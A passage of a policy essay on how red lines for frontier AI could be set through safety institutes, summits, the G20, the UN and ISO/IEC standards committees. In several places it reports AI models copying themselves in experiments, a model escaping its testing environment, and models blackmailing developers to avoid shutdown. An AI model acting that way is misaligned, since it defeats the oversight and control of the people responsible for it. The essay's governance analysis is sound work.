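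Most of these omissions are reasonable in a first document. New evaluators will probably begin with automated tests, and the Network refers them to other organisations' guidance on agents and uplift studies. After a meeting in Seoul in July, the Network said it would focus particularly on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Guidance on interpreting results will be harder to add because members would have to agree on which results are worrying, and their governments may disagree for political reasons.

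### The case for the institutes

Kristina Fort makes the fullest case for giving the institutes a role in standards in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). Fort argues that they combine technical staff with the credibility of a government body, already cooperate internationally and can bring together domestic companies and researchers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on models with downloadable weights, goes further and describes them as uniquely placed to lead work on risk thresholds. Others emphasise their access to models before release. These advantages are all real but weaker than they first appear.

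**Technical staff.** The joint tests show that the institutes have people who can find an error in another laboratory's code, which few standards committees can do. But these skills are unevenly spread: only the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests in the third exercise. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the Office's part. *Beyond the Binary* finds that Singapore's institute concentrates more on particular applications than on frontier safety. Fort pointed out in 2024 that most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff before they could write standards.

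A government safety institute has no model to sell, so its tests should be more credible than a developer's, but it has to answer to politicians. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, reports that the British institute's mandate changed twice in 15 months. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked officials at the American centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report to it informally. A foreign regulator might reasonably want a second laboratory to confirm the centre's findings, although that report does not show that anyone altered a test result.

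**Access to models.** Leading developers let the British institute test models before release. *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026) says no other independent body had achieved such access. Since then, METR and other private assessors have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so the institute's lead is smaller. Its access also depends on the developers' consent and does not extend to the rest of the Network. The first two joint exercises used models that anyone could download. For the Network to test an unreleased model jointly, its developer would have to trust ten members with its secrets instead of one.

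The institutes are therefore well qualified to work out how to run a test, but much less qualified to set the pass mark, because that requires a political mandate and more independence than some of them have.

### Fort's three models

Fort compared three groups of countries that could write AI safety standards with the institutes' help. Fort rated each group on responsiveness (how quickly it can write and revise standards), legitimacy (how widely others would trust them) and expertise.

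| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO/IEC committee on AI, SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

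The first group closely resembles the Network, which has added Kenya and includes Germany and Italy only through the EU. Fort thought it suited to safety thresholds because its members shared similar values and appetite for risk. That assumption was reasonable in 2024 but is much weaker now. President Trump favours what he called "tremendous self-regulation", and his government is setting its own limits for hacking ability in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 established a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating developers are asked to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. In September, CBS News' *White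 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had still not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

Other members cannot adopt a threshold they are not allowed to read. They could set their own, but a developer might then pass the test in London and fail the one in Washington without learning why.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* concludes that the Network's coordinating role is "increasingly nominal" because the US has withdrawn from joint testing. The third exercise's list of participants includes no American body, which supports part of this conclusion. But "nominal" is too strong, because the US hosted the San Diego meeting, remains a member and supplied much of the material for the July guidance through NIST. It still cooperates on measurement methods, so the first group is a workable venue for test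 protocols even if its members cannot agree on thresholds.

China's absence rules out the second group for now. Fort hoped that the American institute could negotiate with a Chinese counterpart, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and expected American suspicion to be the main obstacle. An American centre that joins international work partly to "counter authoritarian influence" will find such talks even harder to justify. But a standard on self-replication would miss important models if Chinese developers ignored it, because several of the models that copied themselves in published experiments were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines show that at least some Chinese researchers are working on the same problem. Without China joining the Network, researchers could start by running its published protocol in a Chinese laboratory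 and comparing results.

The third group has changed least because both countries already take part in ISO and IEC work. Fort suggested that the Seoul signatories could draft a standard quickly and then submit it to SC 42 for wider approval. This is a sensible route for a test protocol, provided the committee can revise the protocol as fast as the models change.

### What the Network can supply

The Network could contribute most by developing a common protocol for each kind of test and measuring how much results vary between laboratories. Until now, drafters have had to guess how large a margin to leave between a warning level and the capability threshold above it. In the reading test from the first exercise, the choice of prompts alone changed the score by 9.4 points. If several institutes measured the variation in a hacking test, a standards committee could base its margin on evidence.

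Suitable tests are starting to appear. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark from the data company Scale that should help American agencies judge the risk of using models in chemistry. Before it could support an international warning level, other institutes would need to run it, and someone would need to show which scores correspond to real help in making a weapon.

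In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian institute proposes that bodies such as the Network's members keep part of each test set secret. They could also receive results that would be dangerous to publish, such as working jailbreaks. The institute also wants almost every result to come with a confidence interval. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. A developer with that score could not show that its model was below a warning level of 85%.

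The Network has no authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, make a developer hand over a model, or stop a release. Its protocols become binding only if governments adopt them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a process in which the institutes agree on the best steps for a particular evaluation and each country then writes those steps into its own rules. The EU is the member best placed to begin, because its code of practice already requires companies that sign it to run valid and reproducible evaluations. An agreed protocol would give the AI Office specific steps to check. The American testing scheme is voluntary and partly classified, so an American developer could follow the protocol in Europe and face a different, secret test at home.

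## AI summits, the G7 and the United Nations

The Network's members can agree on how to run a test, but only their governments can decide which results are unacceptable. Ministers and heads of government discuss that question at the AI summits, the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. These meetings can give standards writers a list of subjects, a deadline and a mandate instructing a named body to do the work. They can also provide legitimacy, since a committee of engineers has no obvious right to decide how much danger the public should accept.

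These forums cannot provide a test method. Ministers meet for a day or two and negotiate wording that dozens of countries can sign. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had to compare code and logs to explain why their scores differed on a school mathematics test. No summit has the time or the staff for such work.

### What governments and companies promised in Seoul

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. According to TIME, they were originally meant to let governments coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the promises that matter most for red lines.

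In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They set a soft deadline, stating "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

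The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by replicating and adapting "without explicit human approval or permission". The wording on replication resembles that of the Beijing statement two months earlier, except that the Beijing scientists also required human assistance.

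The list of subjects was useful, but the ministers committed to less than a red line. A risk can be severe without being unacceptable, and the phrase about mitigations describes a capability threshold rather than a prohibition. The ministers also named nobody to draft the proposals. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the meeting but did not join the agreement.

The companies' promises were firmer. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to a separate set of voluntary commitments the day before. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, gives the terms. Each company would:

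- set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, with advice from its home government as appropriate;
- explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations;
- describe what it would do if a model reached a threshold;
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below the threshold;
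- publish all this in a safety framework before the French summit.

The commitments end with a sentence that is useful to standards writers: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." But the companies did not say who would make the assessment, so each could make its own. They also kept the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they published their reasons. The companies promised to take international standards into account when they assess risks and define thresholds, which could help a future standard.

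### Paris and Delhi

The companies largely did what they had promised. More than a dozen had published frameworks by mid-2025, though much of the wording was too vague to audit. Koessler and colleagues describe the preparatory work that the OECD did on thresholds, an expert survey and a public consultation, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. But governments did not keep their promises, and the summit adopted no thresholds. Stan (2026) recalls in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the American vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against paralysing AI with regulation, and that the United States declined to sign the international statement.

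The declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 no longer contained the promise. It was endorsed by 87 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran (AI Impact Summit, 2026). The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not mention "risk", "safety" or "threshold". Its passage on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a shared, voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks.

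India's government also announced two company pledges, which Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as safety commitments. Pledges by companies could not fulfil a promise that ministers had made.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, called the result of the Delhi summit "another round of generic voluntary promises" in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. She took the American signature as a sign that the AI industry approved of the agenda. The declaration's text supports her first point, because it contains nothing a government could breach. Her second point is harder to prove, since almost any government would sign a declaration this mild. Ministers at the Seoul summit had agreed on specific dangers without China. The Delhi summit brought in China and 60 more countries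 than Seoul, but its declaration names no danger that a tester could look for.

On a panel about standards in Delhi, Joslyn Barnhart, who works on standards at Google DeepMind, said that regulation already refers to standards that do not yet exist, according to Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). Rebecca Weiss, who runs the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, raised the question of what counts as "good enough" and said that industry could not answer it alone. Governments have thus left much of the question to standards bodies, which are reluctant to answer it without governments.

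Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports two priorities: using AI to promote innovation, well-being and social progress, and developing and using it reliably and responsibly. Neither mentions thresholds or red lines. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge. She directed the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, so she has experience running a large scientific collaboration between states.

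Swiss minister Albert Rösti said in July that Switzerland wants to connect norm-setting more closely with science, technology and practical use, and that AI governance must work in practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). A finished test protocol for one subject would suit that aim, but somebody would have to propose it at the Geneva summit.

### The G7 and the G20

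France holds the G7 presidency until 31 December 2026, and in February it named AI safety as a priority. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* hoped that countries in the Hiroshima AI process, an earlier G7 initiative, would take up red lines there. Their progress account, written before July, mentions a conference in Paris under the G7 label but no G7 agreement. It also lists Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris.

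The G20 includes China, India, Brazil and Russia as well as the G7 countries, so an agreement there would cover nearly every frontier developer. The United States, which holds the presidency this year, does not want such an agreement. Before the G20's innovation ministers met in North Carolina on 1 September, a White House official said Washington would ask members not to create new institutions to govern AI. Stan reports that Canada planned to argue for more attention to public trust and safety.

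The agreed text is much closer to the American position. In the Carolina Principles, G20 ministers ask each country to write its own policies and keep its sovereignty over how it governs new technologies, though they still allow for international discussion. They also favour existing rules for each sector over new requirements, according to MeriTalk. This makes sense for a medical device that contains AI, because medical devices already have a regulator, but it works less well for self-replication, which belongs to no sector.

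China's vice minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, told the meeting that the United Nations should be the main channel for setting AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). The two governments therefore disagree about where standards should be set, and they have not yet discussed what a standard should require.

The G20 text nevertheless leaves more room for technical standards than for new regulators. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists "AI for standards and standards for AI" as one of the six subjects on which ministers agreed principles. A test method from an existing committee would fit that agenda far better than an international inspectorate.

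The G20's leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The ministers' statement was part of the preparation for the summit, so a commitment to red lines there would be a sharp reversal. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the United States had stripped down the agenda and that sources saw the summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

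### The United Nations in 2026

Several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries there to agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, saying that incompatible rules would otherwise raise costs and protect nobody. This is the usual commercial argument for a standard, and it may persuade governments that have no interest in red lines.

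Guterres's most specific proposal was a Child Safety Pledge, which Johnson describes in *From AI to 'killer robots'*. Under the pledge, no company should let its AI generate sexual images of children, or offer children a system without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. If a child is in distress, the system should stop and connect the child to a person who can help. The ban on images is a red line in the full sense, and the easiest of the commonly proposed ones to test. The demand for safety tests is much less precise, because Guterres did not specify what score a system would need. He asked countries to adopt the pledge, which is far less than an agreement between them. A second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

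The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs, warned in June that AI could do catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious people, and that governments were adapting too slowly. This warning helps explain why governments should act, but a drafting committee cannot turn it into a requirement. The Global Call's organisers had wanted the panel to produce a short, more technical report on which red lines are clear and verifiable.

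In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, came closer to specifying a red line when he told the Human Rights Council that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. He urged the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chain to agree on international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

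Türk's examples are useful because they are events that an investigator can recognise. By his measure, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was already too powerful. But he did not say what should happen to such a model, or whether an escape counts if testers asked for it. Blackmail in a staged test is also hard to classify, because the evaluators may have left the model few other ways to pursue its goal. Standards bodies would have to answer these questions before a laboratory could apply his test.

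Guterres returned to the subject at the Security Council on 24 November. He asked states to agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", shared ways of assessing and verifying the dangers, and safeguards to match, and he also called for independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Of the year's UN appeals, this came closest to a commission for a red-line standard, since a baseline could serve as a threshold and a common method as its test. However, the Secretary-General cannot commission a standard himself. Even if member states meet his one-year timetable, they will finish about 11 months after the Global Call's deadline.

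### The United States and China

The most concrete line shared by the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, is that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their presidents agreed to this in 2024. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for AI guardrails at a summit in 2026, but the Global Call's organisers do not report a new agreement.

The nuclear agreement shows that rivals can agree when the subject is narrow. Neither government has to reveal a weapon, restrict a company or accept an inspector to endorse it, which also limits what outsiders can verify. The agreement does not rule out AI that only advises the person who decides. Guterres went further in November, calling the integration of AI into nuclear command and communications "a recipe for catastrophe". A rule based on his wording could also exclude advisory systems, and both militaries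 would probably resist it.

### The Global Call's plan and what happened

As of early December 2026, there is no intergovernmental agreement on red lines for frontier AI. The organisers of the Global Call had set out steps by which governments might reach one, or at least begin to negotiate, by the end of the year.

| Step the organisers proposed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Willing countries bring red lines to groups such as the G7 and G20 | France made AI safety a G7 priority; G20 ministers endorsed national policies and existing sector rules |
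| The UN scientific panel publishes a brief on clear and verifiable red lines | The panel gave a general warning of catastrophic harm in June |
| Countries endorse initial red lines in Delhi in February | 87 countries endorsed a declaration without any |
| The Geneva Dialogue in July ends with a document that defines red lines | Guterres proposed a Child Safety Pledge and asked for common tests |
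| By December, the General Assembly invites treaty negotiations, or willing states launch them | In late November, Guterres was still asking states to agree on baselines |

Some governments have agreed on narrower prohibitions. In a non-binding recommendation in 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states called for a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses, but only within the EU. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty. It requires AI systems to be compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but leaves each country to work out what that means for a particular system.

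These texts mostly concern what people do with AI. None gives a threshold at which a frontier model's ability to replicate itself, attack computers or help make a weapon becomes unacceptable. The campaign can fairly claim to have brought the term "red lines" into diplomatic use, since Türk now asks for them by name. It has not achieved the agreement it asked for, and the three and a half weeks left in the year are not enough time to put a binding one into operation.

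### Whether summits should launch red lines one subject at a time

Governments could respond to this record by using summits to launch a red line on a single subject instead of seeking a complete list. Chemical and biological weapons are a natural place to start, because treaties already prohibit them and ministers would not have to settle a new question of values. AI companies also attend the summits, so governments can ask them directly to promise to observe the line. The nuclear agreement suggests that two rivals can accept one narrow rule when a longer list would divide them.

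Supporters can also argue that a few countries could begin without the great powers. The Global Call's organisers cite the 1997 treaty against landmines, which middle powers and campaigners achieved although the largest military powers refused to join. The comparison is weaker for frontier AI. The landmine treaty achieves something even with few members because each member gives up its own mines, whereas a country without a frontier developer has little to give up. Such a country can still refuse to buy models that fail a test, which would matter if enough large markets did the same.

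The main objection to relying on summits is that each host chooses a new theme. The series has moved from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in Delhi, and nobody had to explain why the Seoul proposals never arrived. The gaps between summits have also grown, from about seven months to nine and then twelve, and sixteen months will pass between Delhi and Geneva. In 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposed that the summits develop safeguards for an international agency to monitor, and expected a summit every six to twelve months. Models' ability to replicate has improved much faster than that, so a threshold that ministers approve at one summit could be badly out of date by the next.

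At Seoul, sixteen named companies each promised to publish a document by a certain date, so anyone could check whether they had done it. The ministers made a joint promise for which no one in particular was responsible, and it lapsed when the agenda changed. A summit that starts work on a red line for chemical weapons should therefore name the body that will draft the threshold, pay for the work and set a date for its report. The OPCW, for example, has permanent funding from its member states, so it could continue the work through several changes of summit host, and its scientific advisers have already begun to study the misuse of AI.

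## ISO/IEC and the national and regional standards committees

A standards committee, unlike a summit, continues the same projects regardless of who hosts its next meeting. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, has met regularly since April 2018, and the American standards body ANSI runs its secretariat. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) reports that in November 2025 SC 42 had 51 participating countries, 26 observers and 82 standards published or in development. China, Russia and the United States are all members, so a red-line test that SC 42 approved would have wider backing than one from the Network, which does not include China.

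### How a proposal becomes a standard

SC 42's members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States and BSI for the United Kingdom. Each country has one vote. Participating members must vote on new projects and drafts, while observers receive the documents and may comment. Experts from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups write the drafts. National bodies appoint most of them, but in the working groups they act in a personal capacity.

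A new edition of the ISO/IEC procedural rules (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the stages. It has been in force since 5 October, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026).

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary work item (optional), for subjects not yet ready for a project | Simple majority of participating members voting | Lapses after 24 months without a formal proposal |
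| Proposal | Two-thirds of participating members voting; at least five supporters must supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees |
| Working draft | The working group, by consensus | No fixed period |
| Committee draft (optional) | The chair judges whether members have reached consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for comments |
| Enquiry draft | Two-thirds of participating members voting, with no more than a quarter of all votes negative | 12 weeks |
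| Final draft (only if the text changed after the enquiry vote) | Same as for the enquiry draft | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC staff | 6 weeks |

The limit on negative votes can be the harder condition to meet. If all 51 participating countries vote and no others do, 13 objections block a draft that 38 countries support. But a negative vote counts only if the country gives technical reasons for it, so a country can't object simply because it finds a threshold too lenient or too strict. This rule works badly when countries disagree about how many deaths are tolerable, though it works well for disputes about how to count prompts.

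The default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, not counting time for writing. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached its final vote within 36 months, although an International Standard can get one extension of up to a year. Time that laboratories spend comparing test results does not count towards the limit, so a red-line test that needed such trials could take longer. Three years is realistic. SC 42 approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, in October 2020 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), and the standard came out in December 2023.

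SC 42 can also publish two quicker kinds of document, both of which may contain requirements and need approval in an eight-week vote. A technical specification is for a subject that is still developing, and needs a two-thirds majority. A publicly available specification (PAS) is for urgent needs, and needs only a simple majority. For a PAS, the committee can adopt a text that an outside organisation has already published. After six years at most, the committee has to convert the PAS into another type of document or let it lapse.

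### What existing standards leave to the company

ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 prescribe processes for managing AI and its risks, but neither sets a level of risk that is unacceptable for every company. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation chooses its own risk criteria after considering how it will define and measure likelihood and consequences, including positive consequences. A developer could therefore pick a dangerously high limit, record its reasons and still follow the process. It could also weigh a model's benefits against its risks, which a red line rules out.

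In an Oxford-led project, Ziosi and colleagues compared such standards with the 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta.

| | Risk-management standards | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Top management, with separate oversight and enough staff and money | Named officers or committees; most are vague about resources |
| Risks covered | No list; the company has to search for them | A short list fixed in advance, such as weapons and hacking |
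| Limits | The company sets and justifies its own | Specific thresholds, usually with little justification |
| Analysis | Several techniques, leading to an estimate of likelihood and severity | Mainly model tests, with an unclear link to likelihood and severity |
| Response | Anything from no action to further analysis or new safeguards | Stated safeguards, and in some cases a halt or no release |

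Developers' frameworks add elements that the general standards lack, including early indicators that trigger deeper testing, channels for reporting incidents, and safeguards such as staged release. Meta's framework is especially direct because it ties each level of risk to one of three decisions: stop development, do not release, or release. But developers seldom explain why they chose a particular threshold. Ziosi and colleagues also found it unclear whether one company's tiers for different dangers correspond to the same level of risk. A company might stop over a small risk from hacking but continue despite a larger one from biology, without anyone noticing.

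They recommend combining the strengths of both. Future standards would require developers to justify their thresholds, connect them to likelihood and severity, and decide in advance which results would lead them to strengthen safeguards, stop development or withhold a model. A clause requiring this would have the structure of a red line, but each company would still set its own threshold. Company limits would be better argued, but two developers could still reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

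The other weakness is slow updating. Ziosi and colleagues point out that risk-management standards change far less often than the technology. Under the new ISO and IEC rules, a committee can wait up to five years before reviewing a first edition, and each time it confirms the text, the standard can stand for up to 12 more years. The committee may begin a revision earlier, but the rules don't require it to do so when models improve.

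### The projects under way

Several committees are now writing standards that bear on frontier AI, though most of the projects are at an early stage.

| Project | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Benchmarking and red teaming of text-based generative AI | Registered project with a working-group draft, mid-2026 |
| SC 42 preliminary work item | Safety of AI models, systems and applications | Preliminary, May 2026 |
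| ISO/IEC 25870 | Data for reporting AI incidents | Registered project with a working-group draft, mid-2026 |
| INCITS 594202x (US) | Managing the risks unique to frontier AI | Recruiting participants, June 2026 |
| NIST draft (US) | Testing and evaluation of AI | Outline out for comment, September 2025 |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (EU) | 40 projects, 31 of them meant to support the AI Act | Published or in development, November 2025 |

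**ISO/IEC 42119-8.** Singapore proposed this technical specification, and InDiplomacy (2026) reports that it was on the agenda in April when more than 250 experts met there for SC 42. It would standardise benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The project has moved at an ordinary pace. The vote on the proposal had closed by 10 June 2025, according to a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*). Its German counterpart, DIN, dates the start of the project to 12 September. In mid-2026, ISO still listed it at the first stage after registration. The committee has 36 months to bring it to a final vote, which gives it until September 2028 if counted from DIN's date.

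BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* describes the planned text as qualitative and rules out specific quantitative details, such as a minimum number of prompts. That number matters for a red line because it determines how low a breach rate a test can establish. One laboratory could use 100 independent prompts and another a million, and both could follow the specification. If neither found any breaches, the second laboratory's upper limit on the breach rate would be 10,000 times lower.

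The project also covers only text-to-text systems, such as chatbots and code generators, and only prompt-based attacks. That scope suits tests of whether a model gives advice on weapons, but is poorly suited to agents that use tools to copy themselves. A companion project, described in ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, would give guidance on red teaming for all types of AI.

**Safety of AI models, systems and applications.** Judging by its title, this preliminary item comes closest to red lines. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) identifies its leader as Gealy of SaferAI, who also edits ISO/IEC 42119-8 and co-edits the European standard on AI risk management. Gealy was the second author of the Oxford comparison, so he can take its recommendations directly to the committees. But the preliminary item commits SC 42 to very little, because countries have not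 yet voted to start a project and the item will lapse if nobody makes a formal proposal within 24 months.

ISO lists the **ISO/IEC 25870** project under the title "Data elements for reporting AI system incidents". If every report identified the model and the flaw in the same way, a regulator could add up related small incidents. The Californian and European rules do not yet provide for adding them up. Someone else would still have to decide how many such incidents amount to a breach.

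The American committee INCITS is developing **INCITS 594202x**, a framework for managing the dangers specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI, including biological and cyber threats. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites companies, academics, officials and civil society to take part, and says the work will cover every stage of risk management. This could make the framework more specific than ISO/IEC 23894, but the description does not mention a level at which development must stop.

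NIST is preparing early text on testing that a standards body could take over. According to the Frontier Model Forum's (2025) comments on the outline, NIST recognises that formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) is often not feasible for large models, and that tests of them usually yield probabilities instead of definite answers.

The Forum asked for separate guidance on general-purpose models, and for NIST to contribute the text to SC 42. It also wanted NIST to distinguish the tests a developer runs while building a system from those that show conformity with a standard. A red line needs both kinds of test, but the conformity tests must produce a pass or fail result that outsiders can rely on.

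**CEN-CENELEC JTC 21** is the European committee that writes most of the standards the AI Act relies on for high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment or medical devices. The European Commission's request covers ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. When a standard is finished, consultants check it against the law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding legal duties. The Act itself sets out its bans, and none of the ten subjects involves writing new ones.

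European committees can adopt ISO and IEC standards with or without changes. Hennessy and Mügge found that about 20 of SC 42's projects also appear in JTC 21's plan. If SC 42 wrote a good test for a red line, European committees could adopt it instead of writing their own.

### Prohibitions and numbers in the drafts

The public descriptions of these ISO/IEC, American and European projects contain no prohibitions on what a frontier model may do and no numerical limits on how dangerous it may be. The drafts are still circulating inside the committees, so the wording could change before publication. ISO/IEC 42119-8, however, omits numbers by design, as its proposers announced at the start.

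China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has been more willing to set numerical thresholds. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) tells providers not to collect training data from a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. At least 90% of the model's answers that testers sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

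This document shows that a standards committee can set a pass mark for generative AI and also limit needless refusals. But it isn't a model for the gravest red lines, because it mainly covers content that Chinese law prohibits or restricts, and a 95% refusal rate allows one forbidden answer in 20. That rate might be workable for offensive language, but a criminal who wanted instructions for a nerve agent might get them by asking repeatedly.

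### Whether the process is too slow

If a country proposed a standard on self-replication in January 2027 and SC 42 accepted it in April, the standard would appear in mid-2030 at the pace of ISO/IEC 42001. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, predicts major advances in AI long before then. All the forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

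If they are right, the standard would arrive about three years after the systems it was meant to restrain. Such forecasts are uncertain, and these authors had changed theirs sharply. But their earlier forecasts would not make the timetable adequate, since the author who expected such AI soonest had then given even odds of its arriving before 2029. Drafting with AI would save only some of the time, because the votes and comment periods take 38 weeks by default.

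Defenders of SC 42 can better answer the objection to its procedure by pointing to the publicly available specification (PAS). If an outside organisation had a finished test protocol in January 2027, the chair could put it to an eight-week vote, and SC 42 might publish it by the middle of the year. But nobody has yet written the protocol. A PAS also needs only a simple majority, so if all 51 participating countries voted, 26 could approve a specification that 25 opposed. That would give up much of the broad agreement that makes SC 42 attractive.

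International Standards are also slow to revise. To change a number in one, the committee has to draft an amendment and put it through another 12-week enquiry vote. The committee could update the standard once a year at best, which is too slow for a test of self-replication. A technical specification is easier to amend because it needs only the eight-week vote. The objection therefore rules out starting a full International Standard from scratch and relying on it for the next few years, but it doesn't rule out shorter documents that the committee revises often.

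### Whether industry dominates the seats

Hennessy and Mügge report that civil society groups accuse large technology companies of co-opting JTC 21, and say that its process lacks transparency. Companies do have a practical advantage, because drafting takes years of meetings and a large developer can pay for an expert's time and travel more easily than a charity can.

Industry bodies are also open about their part in the drafting. MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation whose members include AI companies, says it is contributing to ISO/IEC 42119-8 and that another standard in the same series cites its benchmarks as examples. The Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to draw on the Forum's own technical reports. This is not improper, because developers know a great deal about testing their models. But experts who draw on current practice are likely to write standards that developers can meet without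 changing what they do.

According to BSI's page on the Singaporean proposal, model developers increasingly want standard testing methods. They have a commercial reason to want them, because standard methods let customers compare products. They have much less reason to want a common pass mark that their own models might fail. This could explain why the drafts contain testing methods but no limits, but a fear that any numerical limit would soon be out of date would explain it equally well.

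The main reply is that countries cast the votes, and most of SC 42's members have no frontier developer to protect. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* gives Egypt, Brazil and India as examples of the committee's varied membership, and each has the same vote as the United States. Companies also don't hold all the important positions, since Gealy, who leads or edits two of SC 42's most relevant projects, works for a nonprofit. International non-profit organisations can apply for a status that lets them propose projects and nominate experts, but not vote.

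These safeguards protect against companies forcing through a bad standard, but they protect less well against a standard that omits something important. The working group has settled most of the wording by the time of the enquiry vote. A country that sent no expert may not notice that a test lacks a minimum number of prompts, or may not know what number to ask for. National bodies could reduce this risk by paying for independent experts to join the working groups from the start.

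### Whether technical committees may decide what is intolerable

The third objection would stand even if SC 42 were quick and free of commercial influence. Hennessy and Mügge raise it about bias in AI systems. They argue that engineers can measure how differently a system treats two groups but lack the expertise to decide how much difference is acceptable, which is an ethical question. The same applies to deciding what chance of a pandemic is acceptable. Voters can remove a government that sets that chance badly, but few voters would know who represents their country on SC 42.

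Defenders can point to the committee's broad membership and its consensus rules, which require the leadership to hear serious objections and try in good faith to resolve them. Standards committees have also long made choices about safety, since any strength requirement for a ladder accepts that a few will break. That defense is persuasive for ladders, whose risks fall mainly on their users and whose failures are common enough to study. But a frontier model could harm millions of people who never used it, in a kind of disaster that has no track record.

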